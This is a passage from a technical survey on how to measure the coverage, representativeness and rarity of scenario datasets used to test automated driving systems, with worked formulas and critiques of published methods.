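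With $n = 10$, the tag-based coverage is 100 percent. Of the 180 cells, the one with the fewest scenarios has 12. It covers ego lane changes with a vehicle behind in the adjacent lane, during which some vehicle changes lanes to the right. Based on the published table of counts, raising the minimum to $n = 100$ would reduce coverage to 96.6 percent, and raising it to $n = 1{,}000$ would reduce it to about 88 percent. Most of the loss comes from the two categories in which the ego vehicle changes lanes. The paper leaves the choice of $n$ to the user and suggests other statistical methods for setting it.

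Some newer measures combine several coverage scores. *WM-Cov* (2026), a scheme for driving tests in simulators built on learned world models, combines a weighted average of single-dimension coverage with pairwise coverage. If the two parts have equal weight, a test suite that contains every individual value but only 40 percent of the pairs scores 70 percent, the same as a suite with 70 percent of each. One dimension is how the system fails. A system that never crashes leaves the crash entries empty, so coverage can fall when the system improves.

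### Whether the catalogue describes everything in the recordings

The tag-based measure counts only scenarios defined in the catalogue. If the catalogue has no category for a motorcycle riding between lanes, the database will omit any such events in the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues propose three further measures of how much of the recorded data the categories cover.

The time-based measure takes every moment $t$ in the set of recorded moments $\mathcal{T}$ and counts the scenarios in progress, $M(t)$:

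$$\text{Coverage}_{T}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\min\big(n,\,M(t)\big)$$

With $n = 1$, this metric is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario. Higher values of $n$ account for simultaneous scenarios, such as the car ahead braking while another overtakes.

The actor-based measure is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario. The analyst decides who is relevant, for example everyone who comes within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. A car that is close for a minute and takes part in a scenario for one second counts in full, so a third measure, actor-over-time coverage, includes duration:

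$$\text{Coverage}_{AT} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i}{r_i}$$

Of $m$ relevant road users, road user $i$ is relevant for a time $r_i$ and is in at least one scenario for $c_i$ of that time. For example, three cars are near the ego vehicle. The first is relevant for 10 seconds and takes part in a scenario throughout, the second is relevant for 8 seconds and takes part for 2, and the third never takes part. Actor-based coverage is 2/3, and actor-over-time coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

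On HighD, about 75 percent of the recorded moments fell within a scenario. In the remaining quarter, the ego vehicle had either no other vehicles around it or only vehicles that fitted none of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues report that adding a category called "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the time-based coverage to 100 percent. This category describes an empty road reasonably well, but it would also include any moment in which something unusual happened beside or behind the ego vehicle while the lane ahead was clear.

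The actor-based results are more informative because they show where the catalogue lacks scenarios. Every vehicle that came within 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in its own lane was a main actor in some scenario. At 15 metres, some vehicles were not, because in traffic jams the car in front of the leading car is also close, and no category includes it. Coverage dropped substantially when the analysts included neighbouring lanes, and again when they included vehicles behind. Only one of the ten categories has a main actor that may stay behind the ego vehicle throughout. An engineer concerned about rear-end collisions could use these results to decide which category to add next.

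However, adding categories to improve the time-based and actor-based scores may lower the tag-based score. New categories tend to be rare and contain few scenarios, so a catalogue that describes more of the recordings will usually have more cells below the minimum count.

### What 100 percent means

The HighD result, 100 percent tag coverage with $n = 10$, is correct, but it doesn't measure coverage of weather, light or road surface because none of the 18 tags describes them. A dataset recorded entirely on dry summer afternoons or entirely in snow could get the same score. De Gelder and colleagues intend users to derive the tags from the ODD, with the help of the standard ISO 34504, and expect real applications to need more of them. They used HighD to illustrate the method, but a reader who saw only the percentage would not know that.

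A coverage score depends as much on how the tags are divided into bins as on the tags themselves. *BDD100K* (2018) presents a large American driving dataset in which each image has one of six weather conditions, one of six scene types and one of three times of day. Pairing values from different categories gives 72 possible pairs. As *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out, the tags have no levels of severity, so drizzle and a cloudburst are both "rainy". A dataset with these tags could therefore contain all 72 pairs even if all its rain were light. If an engineer then divided "rainy" into light, moderate and heavy, there would be eight kinds of weather and 90 possible pairs, of which the dataset would still have 72. Its coverage would fall from 100 to 80 percent with no change to its images.

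The same 2026 paper shows the effect of a minimum count on real data. It groups BDD100K images into six regimes: city streets, highways and residential areas, each by day and by night. All six contain images, so coverage is 100 percent if one image per regime is enough. For a study of pedestrian detection, the researchers required at least 200 test images and 500 people per regime. Coverage under that requirement is 50 percent, because only three regimes qualified (city streets by day and by night, and residential areas by day).

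No general rule exists for making these choices. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the criticism that combinatorial testing, like other methods of selecting parameters, offers no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful. Cody and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a classifier on rotated handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy fell as the digits were rotated, and a related score, which compares two datasets, tracked the decline. When they left out one of their four factors, the correlation disappeared because the remaining factors hardly changed with rotation. Similarly, a coverage score can reflect difficulty for a driving model only if its tags include the conditions that cause the difficulty, and the developers may not know what those are.

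Very broad categories can inflate the percentage, as can false tags. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a catalogue with only two categories, driving on motorways and driving on all other roads, which covers every moment of every recording.

Defenders of these measures accept that the percentage is relative but argue that it is still useful. The argument goes back to *Situation coverage* (Alexander, H. Hawkins and Rae, 2015), which sets two practical requirements for a coverage measure: testers must be able to calculate a percentage, and they must be able to reach 100 percent under realistic conditions. Kilometres driven fail the first requirement because there is no total to divide by, and the number of faults found fails it because nobody knows how many faults there are.

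*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published measures by these conditions. Some give no percentage, such as a count of the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a dataset. That count should level off as recordings accumulate, but the analyst does not know at what value and so cannot easily decide when to stop collecting. The tag-based measure meets both conditions, and anyone can look up the cells that keep the score below 100 percent. In the Bosch example, where the score was 54.5 percent, this kind of lookup identified 146 missing pairs and then 15 scenes to produce.

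This defence works when the percentage is used to guide data collection. It is weaker when a manufacturer offers the percentage as evidence of safety, because the manufacturer may also have chosen the tags, bins and minimum count. Although a low score shows that the dataset falls short of the list, a score of 100 percent shows only that it covers everything listed, so an assessor would have to examine the list itself. The 2024 paper leaves suitable thresholds to future work and notes that 100 percent may not be necessary, since some combinations hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in on a road with a single lane.

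Coverage also does not account for how common each condition is on the road, which representativeness measures. Nor can it reveal categories missing from both the list and the recordings.

### Coverage of a parameter space

Tags do not distinguish the mild cut-in described earlier from the violent one. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (Glasmacher, Schuldes et al., 2023) makes this distinction by using the scenario parameters directly. It represents each scenario as a point in a space with one axis per parameter, and draws an ellipsoid around the point to mark the region where no further scenario is necessary. The covered space is the union of all the ellipsoids.

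For the cut-ins, an engineer might choose an ellipse that extends 5 km/h in speed and 2 metres in distance. The mild cut-in, at 80 km/h and 20 metres, would cover one at 82 km/h and 21 metres, since $(2/5)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 0.41$, which is less than 1. It would not cover one at 84 km/h and 21.5 metres, for which the sum is 1.2. The violent cut-in, at 70 km/h and 8 metres, would be far outside the ellipse.

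To get a percentage, Glasmacher and colleagues need the total space that scenarios could fill, and they estimate it from the data. As they add scenarios in random order, the covered space grows quickly at first and then more slowly, because new ellipsoids increasingly overlap old ones. They fit a curve to this growth:

$$V(x) = a\left(1 - e^{-b x^c}\right) + V_{\text{pre}}$$

$V(x)$ is the space covered by $x$ scenarios, $V_{\text{pre}}$ is any space covered beforehand, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the fit. The curve levels off at $a + V_{\text{pre}}$, and coverage is the space filled so far divided by that limit. Coverage was 81.52 percent on inD, a set of drone recordings of intersections, using 13,599 scenarios with two parameters each, the speeds at which a road user entered and left.

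This percentage does not depend on an expert's list, because the limit comes from the recordings. It means that the dataset had filled about 82 percent of the space that more data of the same kind would eventually fill. Speeds that never occur at those intersections hardly count toward the total, so the dataset could have a large gap for a system that must also handle faster roads, and the score would not reflect it. The result also depends on the ellipsoids the engineer chooses. The researchers found that the fitted curve overestimates coverage when the ellipsoids are large.

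Errors in the data can inflate measured coverage. Glasmacher and colleagues also tried an internal dataset of about 1.6 million trajectories, a few of them faulty. The fit did not settle, because faulty trajectories fall in unusual parts of the space and keep enlarging the area counted as covered. For example, a tracking error that looks like a car leaving a junction at 200 km/h would count as new coverage.

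The method also becomes harder to apply with more parameters. If an engineer needs to divide each parameter's range into ten steps, two parameters produce 100 regions and six produce a million. De Gelder and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach promising as a complement to tags. Tags could show whether the database has any cut-ins at night, and parameter coverage could show whether those cut-ins include both gentle and violent ones.

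### Situation coverage and whether it finds faults

Alexander and colleagues developed situation coverage for testing robots, including driverless cars. It is the share of all the situations a robot could meet in which testers have tried it. Testers who only check each written requirement will miss situations that the requirements' writers forgot. In one of the paper's invented examples, a delivery robot with no concept of snow swerves onto snow-covered grass and cannot stop.

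To make coverage countable, the paper reduces road junctions to 15 shapes, formed from roads in up to four compass directions, and other road users to four types: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian. A checklist needs 19 items to test each shape and each type at least once, and 60 to test each type at each shape. An item is covered only if the vehicle under test has to respond to the other road user at that junction. A simulation whose map contains both a heavy goods vehicle and a crossroads may therefore not cover that combination, because the vehicle under test may never meet the heavy goods vehicle there.

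Every such checklist assumes that the system behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all situations that share a box. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis. In their example of how it can fail, a car's software might not allow for the time a long lorry takes to clear a junction, but the fault shows only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions at particular moments. Testers could tick all 60 boxes without seeing it. They conclude that a checklist needs a theory of why its divisions matter, and that researchers should check it by planting faults in a system and seeing whether the tests find them.

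In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) carried out such an experiment with a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They described each map by three distances, such as that from the start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which they call arbitrary, giving 216 cells. Given the same computing time, one test generator produced random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell, while the other ran every map it produced.

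The coverage-guided generator filled about 80 percent of the cells and the random one 36 percent, but both found all seven planted faults. Maps revealed an average of 5.05 faults with the coverage-guided generator and 4.50 with the random one. In a further series with coverage between 38 and 68 percent, coverage explained only about 17 percent of the variation in how many runs found a fault ($r^2 = 0.17$).

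The experiment could hardly have shown a large advantage for coverage. The researchers had picked the seven faults from a set of 20 because they were easy to trigger, and about a third of the runs had an accident even with no planted fault. They suggested that coverage would help more with faults that need several conditions at once.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, tested a version of that idea in the CARLA simulator. A camera-guided car met another vehicle at a T-junction in varying weather. In an earlier CARLA experiment with crude faults, random tests had found more failures than coverage-guided ones. Proma and Alexander used subtler faults. For example, they raised the confidence the detector needed to report a car from 0.70 to 0.80, rather than to 0.95 as in the earlier experiment. They expected coverage-guided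 tests to do better this time, but random tests again revealed the faults at least as well.

These results are weak evidence against the claim that more coverage finds more faults. With one of the planted faults, the coverage-guided tests recorded fewer failures than with no fault, which suggests that chance or quirks of the simple car affected the counts. The generator balanced each condition separately and did not aim to cover pairs of conditions. The experiment also counted failures, which favours a method that produces many similar crashes over one that spreads its tests across different situations. A fairer comparison would count the distinct causes of failure that each method found, in a vehicle that rarely crashes without a planted fault.

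## Scoring how closely a dataset matches real traffic

Suppose testers run a driving system through 400 scenes: 100 on dry days, 100 on dry nights, 100 in rain and 100 in fog. On the roads where the system will work, these conditions make up 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent of driving. The test suite has complete coverage, even if each condition needs at least 100 scenes, but fog is 12.5 times as common in the suite as on the road. A representativeness score measures this mismatch as a distance between the conditions' shares of the suite and their shares of real driving.

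### Two distances between lists of shares

To compute the total variation distance, an analyst adds up the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi,\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\pi_k - \theta_k|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of condition $k$ in the suite and $\theta_k$ its share on the road. The differences in the example are 45, 5, 17 and 23 percentage points, so the distance is 0.45. Testers would have to replace 45 percent of the scenes (180 of the 400) to match the road. The distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no conditions in common.

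The Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory and uses ratios of shares instead of differences. Its building block is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which becomes infinite if $q$ lacks a condition that $p$ contains. To avoid this, the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with the average of the two, $m = (\pi+\theta)/2$:

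$$D_{\text{JS}}(\pi,\theta) = \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\theta\,\|\,m)$$

The divergence for the example is 0.138 with natural logarithms (maximum 0.693) or 0.199 with base-2 logarithms (maximum 1), so a reported value is ambiguous unless the base is given. The divergence is also more sensitive to rare conditions than the total variation distance is. A condition with a share of 2 percent in one distribution and 12 percent in the other adds about seven times as much to the divergence as a condition with shares of 40 and 50 percent, while both gaps add the same amount to the total variation distance.

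Neither distance accounts for how dangerous each condition is. A suite with shares of 72, 20, 8 and 0 percent has a total variation distance of only 0.02 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.007, yet it contains no fog. If the system fails in fog, this suite is worse than the even one, despite its far better score.

As with coverage, comparing one factor at a time can miss gaps in combinations of factors, such as rain at night. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) criticize an earlier study for comparing speeds and following distances separately.

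### Distances for continuous parameters

Speeds and gaps have no natural categories. If an analyst puts a boundary at 20 metres, cut-ins at 19 and 21 metres fall in different bins, and the total variation distance treats them as no more alike than cut-ins at 19 and 60 metres. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If every cut-in in a suite is two metres closer than its counterpart on the road, the Wasserstein distance is two metres.

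The researchers used the metric to judge artificial scenarios. From 63 hours of driving, mostly on motorways, they took 1,150 episodes in which the car ahead slowed down. They described each episode with 53 numbers, including its duration and the lead car's acceleration at 50 moments, and compressed these to a few. They then fitted a statistical model to 920 of the episodes, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and compared these with the 230 they had held back.

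A generator that merely copies its source recordings can do well in such a comparison while adding no variety. The researchers' score therefore includes a penalty:

$$M = W(Z,G) + \beta\,\big(W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $G$ the generated set, $X$ the source recordings and $Z$ the held-out recordings. The penalty grows when the generated scenarios are closer to the source recordings than to the held-out ones. Lower scores are better. With $\beta = 0.25$, copying the source scored 0.967 and the model with four compressed parameters scored 0.843. The two were about equal on Wasserstein distance alone.

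### Reweighting test results by exposure

Testers can fill a suite with rare scenes and still estimate the failure rate on the road by weighting the results, as in the earlier example of stop signs in fog. Suppose the system fails in 0, 1, 5 and 20 percent of scenes in the four conditions, respectively.

| Condition | Share of suite | Share of road | Failure rate | Part of suite average | Part of road rate |
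|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 25% | 70% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Dry night | 25% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Rain | 25% | 8% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Fog | 25% | 2% | 20% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 6.5% | 1.0% |

The suite's average failure rate of 6.5 percent is weighted as if a quarter of all driving took place in fog. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of real driving, $F = \sum_k \theta_k f_k$, gives 1.0 percent.

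The unweighted average can be wrong by at most the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, this limit is 0.45 × 20, or 9 percentage points, and the actual error is 5.5 points. Reweighting removes this error only if the scenes within each condition are typical of that condition. If all 100 fog scenes show dense fog, the 20 percent failure rate is too high for fog in general, and no weighting of the four conditions will correct it. Reweighting also cannot help the suite without fog, because it has no fog failure rate to weight.

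Scene selection can also account for frequency from the start. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that samples a relatively small set of tests from a large database of human driving to reflect both everyday situations and rare, dangerous ones.

Once testers know the four failure rates well, for instance from long simulations, the remaining uncertainty is in the road shares, and most of it comes from fog, the rarest condition. Suppose the shares are estimated from 500 randomly chosen road scenes, 10 of them with fog. The 95 percent interval for the true share of fog is then 1.0 to 3.6 percent. Multiplying by fog's failure rate of 20 percent gives a contribution to the total of between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. The same calculation for rain, with 40 scenes, gives 0.3 to 0.5. Fog adds the most uncertainty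 because its share is very uncertain relative to its size and its failure rate is high.

With only 100 test runs per condition, sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty. Zero failures in 100 dry-day runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent. At a weight of 70 percent, dry days alone could then contribute 2.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, twice the whole estimate. These testers should add ordinary daytime runs before they spend more on fog tests.

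### The Warwick method for unknown road shares

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick object that most methods treat a sample of recorded driving as if it matched real traffic exactly. Their method treats the share of each kind of scene in real traffic as unknown, and combines an analyst's prior belief about those shares with counts of observed scenes.

The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible list of shares that adds up to 100 percent. It has two settings. The prior mean $y_k$ is the analyst's best guess for condition $k$, perhaps from experts or national statistics. The prior strength $n_0$ expresses confidence in that guess, and works like a number of imaginary scenes added to the real ones. If $c_k$ of $n$ observed scenes belong to condition $k$, the updated estimate is

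$$E[\theta_k] = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

Because nobody can justify one exact strength, the analyst chooses a range and calculates the distance at both ends. For example, an expert guesses that four categories of road scene make up 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent of traffic, with fog last, and a sample of 100 scenes divides 70, 20, 8 and 2. With a strength of 5, the estimated share of fog is 2.1 percent and the distance from the even suite is 0.445. With a strength of 20, the share is 2.5 percent and the distance is 0.433. The score is the interval from 0.433 to 0.445.

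The paper illustrates its method numerically, without field data. It uses five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which make 32 categories. Some factors depend on others; for example, bad weather is more frequent on urban roads than on motorways. The suite of 1,600 synthetic scenes deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions, with bad weather weighted at 1.4 times its assumed value, urban roads at 1.3 times and night at 1.25 times. With prior strengths from 5 to 20, the total variation distance lies between 0.00114 and 0.00452 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.00000 and 0.00004. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is highly representative.

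That conclusion does not follow, because the example reports no separate sample of road scenes. The counts that update the prior appear to be the suite's own. If so, the prior contributes at most 20 imaginary scenes and the suite contributes 1,600, so the estimated road distribution can hardly differ from the suite's. The distance between them could not exceed 20/1,620, or 0.012, even if the suite had nothing in common with the assumed road. Comparing the suite directly with the assumed road shares, with the paper's probabilities and weights, gives a distance of about 0.11. The paper does name the dependence between the two distributions as a problem for future work.

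The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it shows how the result changes with the strength of the prior but uses only the average estimate at each strength. In the example with 100 road scenes, sampling error alone means the share of dry days could be about 60 to 79 percent, so the distance could be roughly 0.35 to 0.54. An analyst could include sampling error by drawing many possible sets of shares from the updated Dirichlet distribution and computing the distance for each.

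Chance also makes good suites look bad when there are many categories. If traffic on a road were spread evenly over 32 categories and a suite matched it perfectly, a sample of 100 road scenes would still show an average distance of about 0.22. With 1,600 scenes, the figure falls to about 0.06. A score therefore means little without the size of the road sample. Hypothesis tests, which check whether real and synthetic scenarios differ by more than chance would explain, have the opposite weakness, because a poor catalogue can pass when there are few recordings. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, a guide from the Austrian research institute AIT, notes that the result depends on the test's statistical power.

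### Where the road shares come from

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite two earlier approaches that rely on outside statistics. By their account, *Statistical consideration of the representativeness of open road tests* (Langner, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) calculates a statistical distance between the data from open-road test drives and reference statistics for the ODD. *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein, 2022) presents a framework that combines several data sources and extends the comparison to weather and road parameters.

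Hiller (2024), in *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data*, describes a full procedure that uses reference data from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and from the German weather service. Software matches each recorded drive to the map and looks up the weather. It then compares how often a value or combination of values, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway in rain, occurs in the recordings and in the reference data. It also calculates how many more kilometres a developer must record to balance the dataset. This is simple for a single condition. If 400 of 10,000 recorded kilometres are rainy and the target is 8 percent, the developer needs about 435 more kilometres, all in rain. But every kilometre also has a road type and a speed limit, so Hiller treats balancing all the conditions together as an optimisation problem.

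Maps give the length of each kind of road, but a road type's share of the network can differ greatly from its share of the traffic. If a region has 10 kilometres of motorway with 50,000 vehicles a day and 90 kilometres of country lanes with 1,000, the motorway is 10 percent of the network but carries 85 percent of the distance driven. Hiller therefore also matches the reference data to traffic volumes. Map entries also vary in quality. *Big Spatial Data Analytics*, from the German geodata institute HeiGIT, points to the lack of standardised methods for producing OpenStreetMap data.

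Weather services report how often it rains at a place, but a driving system's exposure to rain depends on how much people drive there when it rains. If most of the rain falls at three in the morning, when few people drive, the weather record overstates the share of driving done in rain.

Traffic counters could supply the missing volumes, but permanent and periodic stations cover only a limited set of roads. *Locally Calibrated OpenStreetMap GPS Traces for Traffic Volume Estimation* (Schötz, Schöll and Limbrunner, 2026) tests whether public GPS traces can be used to estimate volumes on the other roads. It matches 676 million GPS points from 2013 with roads in three countries and calibrates the density of traces against official counts. People who upload their journeys may not drive where everyone else does, and traces from 2013 miss later changes in traffic.

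Accident records are the easiest source to misuse because they mix how often a condition occurs with how dangerous it is. If human drivers crashed in proportion to the failure rates in the table, dry nights would account for 20 percent of accidents, rain for 40 percent and fog for 40 percent. A suite built to match those records would be 40 percent fog and contain no dry days. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles and human drivers without using mileage, and notes that this comparison can't give crash rates. Accident records also contain errors. In *Methodological considerations with data uncertainty in road safety analysis*, Schlögl and Stütz (2019) use Austrian data to show that the time and place of accidents can be uncertain and that accident records are difficult to link to other sources.

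A reference figure that is accurate for one place can be wrong for another. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that research by the robotaxi company Waymo found drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. The time of day also matters. Waymo (2026) compared 127 million miles of its own driving with human driving at the same places, days and times. It estimated that its cars had been in 359 fewer injury crashes, with 53 percent of that reduction between 8 pm and 4 am. A reference drawn from daytime traffic would leave out the hours that account for most of that difference.

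### A comparison with independent recordings

The most direct way to check how closely a dataset matches real traffic is to compare it with a separate recording of traffic in the place of interest. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* The Waymo dataset contains 103,354 twenty-second clips from six American urban areas and has had no new driving added since 2021. For comparison, they filmed driverless taxis and the surrounding traffic from a helicopter in Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023.

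Researchers studied how vehicles brake to a stop behind another car, using 38 cases from Phoenix and 775 from the Waymo clips. From the clips, they estimated the probability of each change in speed and gap over a tenth of a second, then applied those probabilities to the Phoenix cases, allowing for measurement error. In five of the 38 cases, the average probability of these changes was below 0.3, too low to fit the behaviour in the clips. The Waymo dataset contained too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking.

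At green lights, the Phoenix taxis crossed about two seconds after the human-driven car ahead, a shorter interval than any of the 169 intervals in the dataset. That comparison includes only seven taxis, and the evidence on human drivers is firmer. The second car in a queue followed the first by an average of 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data (1,031 cases), compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study that filmed three American intersections (470 cases).

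Zhang and colleagues name several possible causes: newer taxi software, differences between cities, and smoothing by Waymo's software, which can remove sudden movements from the tracks. Their reference data is narrow because they filmed only in clear weather between 11 am and 5 pm. The remedy depends on the cause. If the dataset has too few short gaps, a developer can give more weight to the ones it has, but if smoothing has erased them, only new recordings or less processed data can restore them.

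## Scoring rare scenarios and estimating what is missing

A close match with real traffic is weak evidence that a dataset covers rare scenes, because those scenes carry little weight in the comparison. In the earlier example, the suite without fog differed from the road shares by only 0.02. Engineers therefore score rarity separately. They can also use long-established statistical methods to estimate how much of real traffic a dataset has never recorded.

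### Four meanings of "rare"

In discussions of driving data, "rare", "long-tail" and "edge case" can refer to any of four properties. A scene may seldom occur on the road, have few similar examples in the dataset, be difficult for a particular model, or be dangerous. The safety specialist Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Such children are common outside a school on a wet afternoon, but a dataset may contain none, and the danger depends on where the child is walking. The four properties can also part in other ways:

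| Scene | Frequency on the road | Density in the dataset | Difficulty for a detector | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian carrying a disco ball along the pavement | Very low | Probably zero | Perhaps high | Low |
| Distant pedestrian almost hidden by a parked van | High | High | High | Low until the pedestrian steps out |
| Car cutting in 8 metres ahead on a dry day | Low | Low | Low | High |
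| Snowy street, for a model trained in Phoenix | High in a northern winter | Zero | Probably high | Moderate |

The disco ball example comes from Ed Olson, head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, who described it to Tech Brew (2026). The other scenes are illustrations. The distinction matters in practice because recording more snow will probably help the model from Phoenix, while recording more hidden pedestrians mostly adds images that show little.

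### Frequency on the road

The simplest score is the number of times a scenario occurs per hour or kilometre. De Gelder and colleagues' review of scenario metrics presents such estimates alongside the coarser scale in ISO 26262. Class E4 covers situations that almost certainly occur in a single drive. E3, E2 and E1 cover lower frequencies, each an order of magnitude apart, and E0 covers situations that engineers consider incredible.

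Analysts can count how often a category of scenario occurs, but for individual scenarios they estimate a probability density over the parameters and treat values at its edges as rare. Where they set that boundary can matter legally, because UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The review describes a method that takes "reasonably foreseeable" to mean the range containing 99 percent of the distribution, and assumes that the parameters are independent. If gap and closing speed are related, an ordinary gap and an ordinary speed may hardly ever occur together, and this method will not flag the combination as rare.

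A rare scenario may already be well known. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calling a scenario "novel" only if it is both rare and distinct from known ones, which requires measuring the distance between scenarios as well as counting how often they occur.

### Surrogate measures of danger

Recorded crashes are too few to count, so analysts score danger with surrogate safety measures, also called criticality measures. These use the movements of road users to estimate how close they came to a crash. The best known is time to collision, the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $\Delta v$:

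$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v}$$

Time to collision is 3.6 seconds for the mild cut-in described at the start and about 1 second for the violent one. But it is infinite when one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres and both are doing 100 km/h, because the gap is not closing. If the leading car brakes hard, they will probably crash. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, reveals this danger because it is only 0.18 seconds.

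Other measures express how hard a driver must brake or steer to avoid contact, how much energy a crash would involve, or how likely a crash is given uncertainty about what others will do. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every scenario.

How dangerous a scenario is also depends on the system under test. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a motorway scenario with a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of a driving system moves into the gap and ends up too close to one of the cars, which reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same scenario is of little use for testing its lane changes.

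### Rare example mining

Many rare objects have no category of their own. Most label lists use "vehicle" for both a family car and an oddly loaded flatbed trailer. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Waymo for finding such objects. The paper distinguishes rare objects, which a detector handles badly because it has seen few like them, from hard ones. Hard objects, such as a car almost entirely hidden behind another, stay ambiguous however much data the detector has seen.

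Their main score measures density in a space of learned features. A detector trained on a small labelled set processes all the recordings. For each object it finds, software extracts the detector's internal numbers at that position, then compresses and rescales them. A normalising flow, a type of network that learns probability densities, then estimates how common such numbers are. The rarity of an object with features $x_i$ is

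$$r_i = -\log p(x_i)$$

so objects with few neighbours in the feature space get high scores.

Another score uses disagreement between models. Five detectors of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, each give the object a confidence value, or zero if they miss it. Values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.16, while five values of 0.9 have a variance of zero. Variance is high for both rare and hard objects, so to filter out the hard ones, the researchers keep only objects that are less than 50 metres away and have more than 200 points from the lidar, a laser scanner.

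Software then picks the highest-scoring detection, and a person labels that object's whole track, meaning its path through the recording. The software discards every other detection that overlaps the track, so repeated detections of one unusual lorry don't use up the labelling budget. These steps repeat until the budget runs out. An automatic labeller supplies the remaining boxes, and the developers retrain the detector on both the human and automatic labels.

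In the main experiment, people had labelled 10 percent of the recordings, and each method chose 1,268 further tracks, about 3 percent of the rest. Vehicles more than 7 metres long stood in for rare vehicles.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Density | 30.6% |
| Density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

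A detector trained on the 10 percent plus automatic labels had an average precision of 0.436 on large vehicles. Adding the mined tracks raised this to about 0.57, a relative gain of 31 percent, while a detector with human labels for everything reached 0.602. Mining 6 percent of the tracks instead of 3 matched the fully human-labelled detector. When the researchers sorted labelled objects by density, every detector found a smaller share of the objects in the sparser groups, so objects with lower density were also harder to detect. But low density and difficulty are different properties, since choosing tracks by the detector's actual errors gave only 0.341 on large vehicles, no better than choosing at random.

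The result is hard to generalise because the experiment used size as a stand-in for rarity. Simply picking the largest predicted boxes gave 0.498 on large vehicles, slightly more than the 0.483 from the density score without the stronger automatic labeller. The density score did better on all vehicles together (0.882 against 0.865), which suggests that it also helps find other useful examples, but the experiment did not directly measure any other kind of rarity.

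The method cannot select an object that the detector misses completely. The highest-scoring labelled objects included labelling mistakes as well as truck ramps and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, so a person has to separate the mistakes from the rare objects.

### Long-tail datasets and their thresholds

Waymo later applied the idea to whole scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each for training and testing end-to-end models. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but recordings of that number and length would total about 22. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the set to compare models in long-tail scenes.

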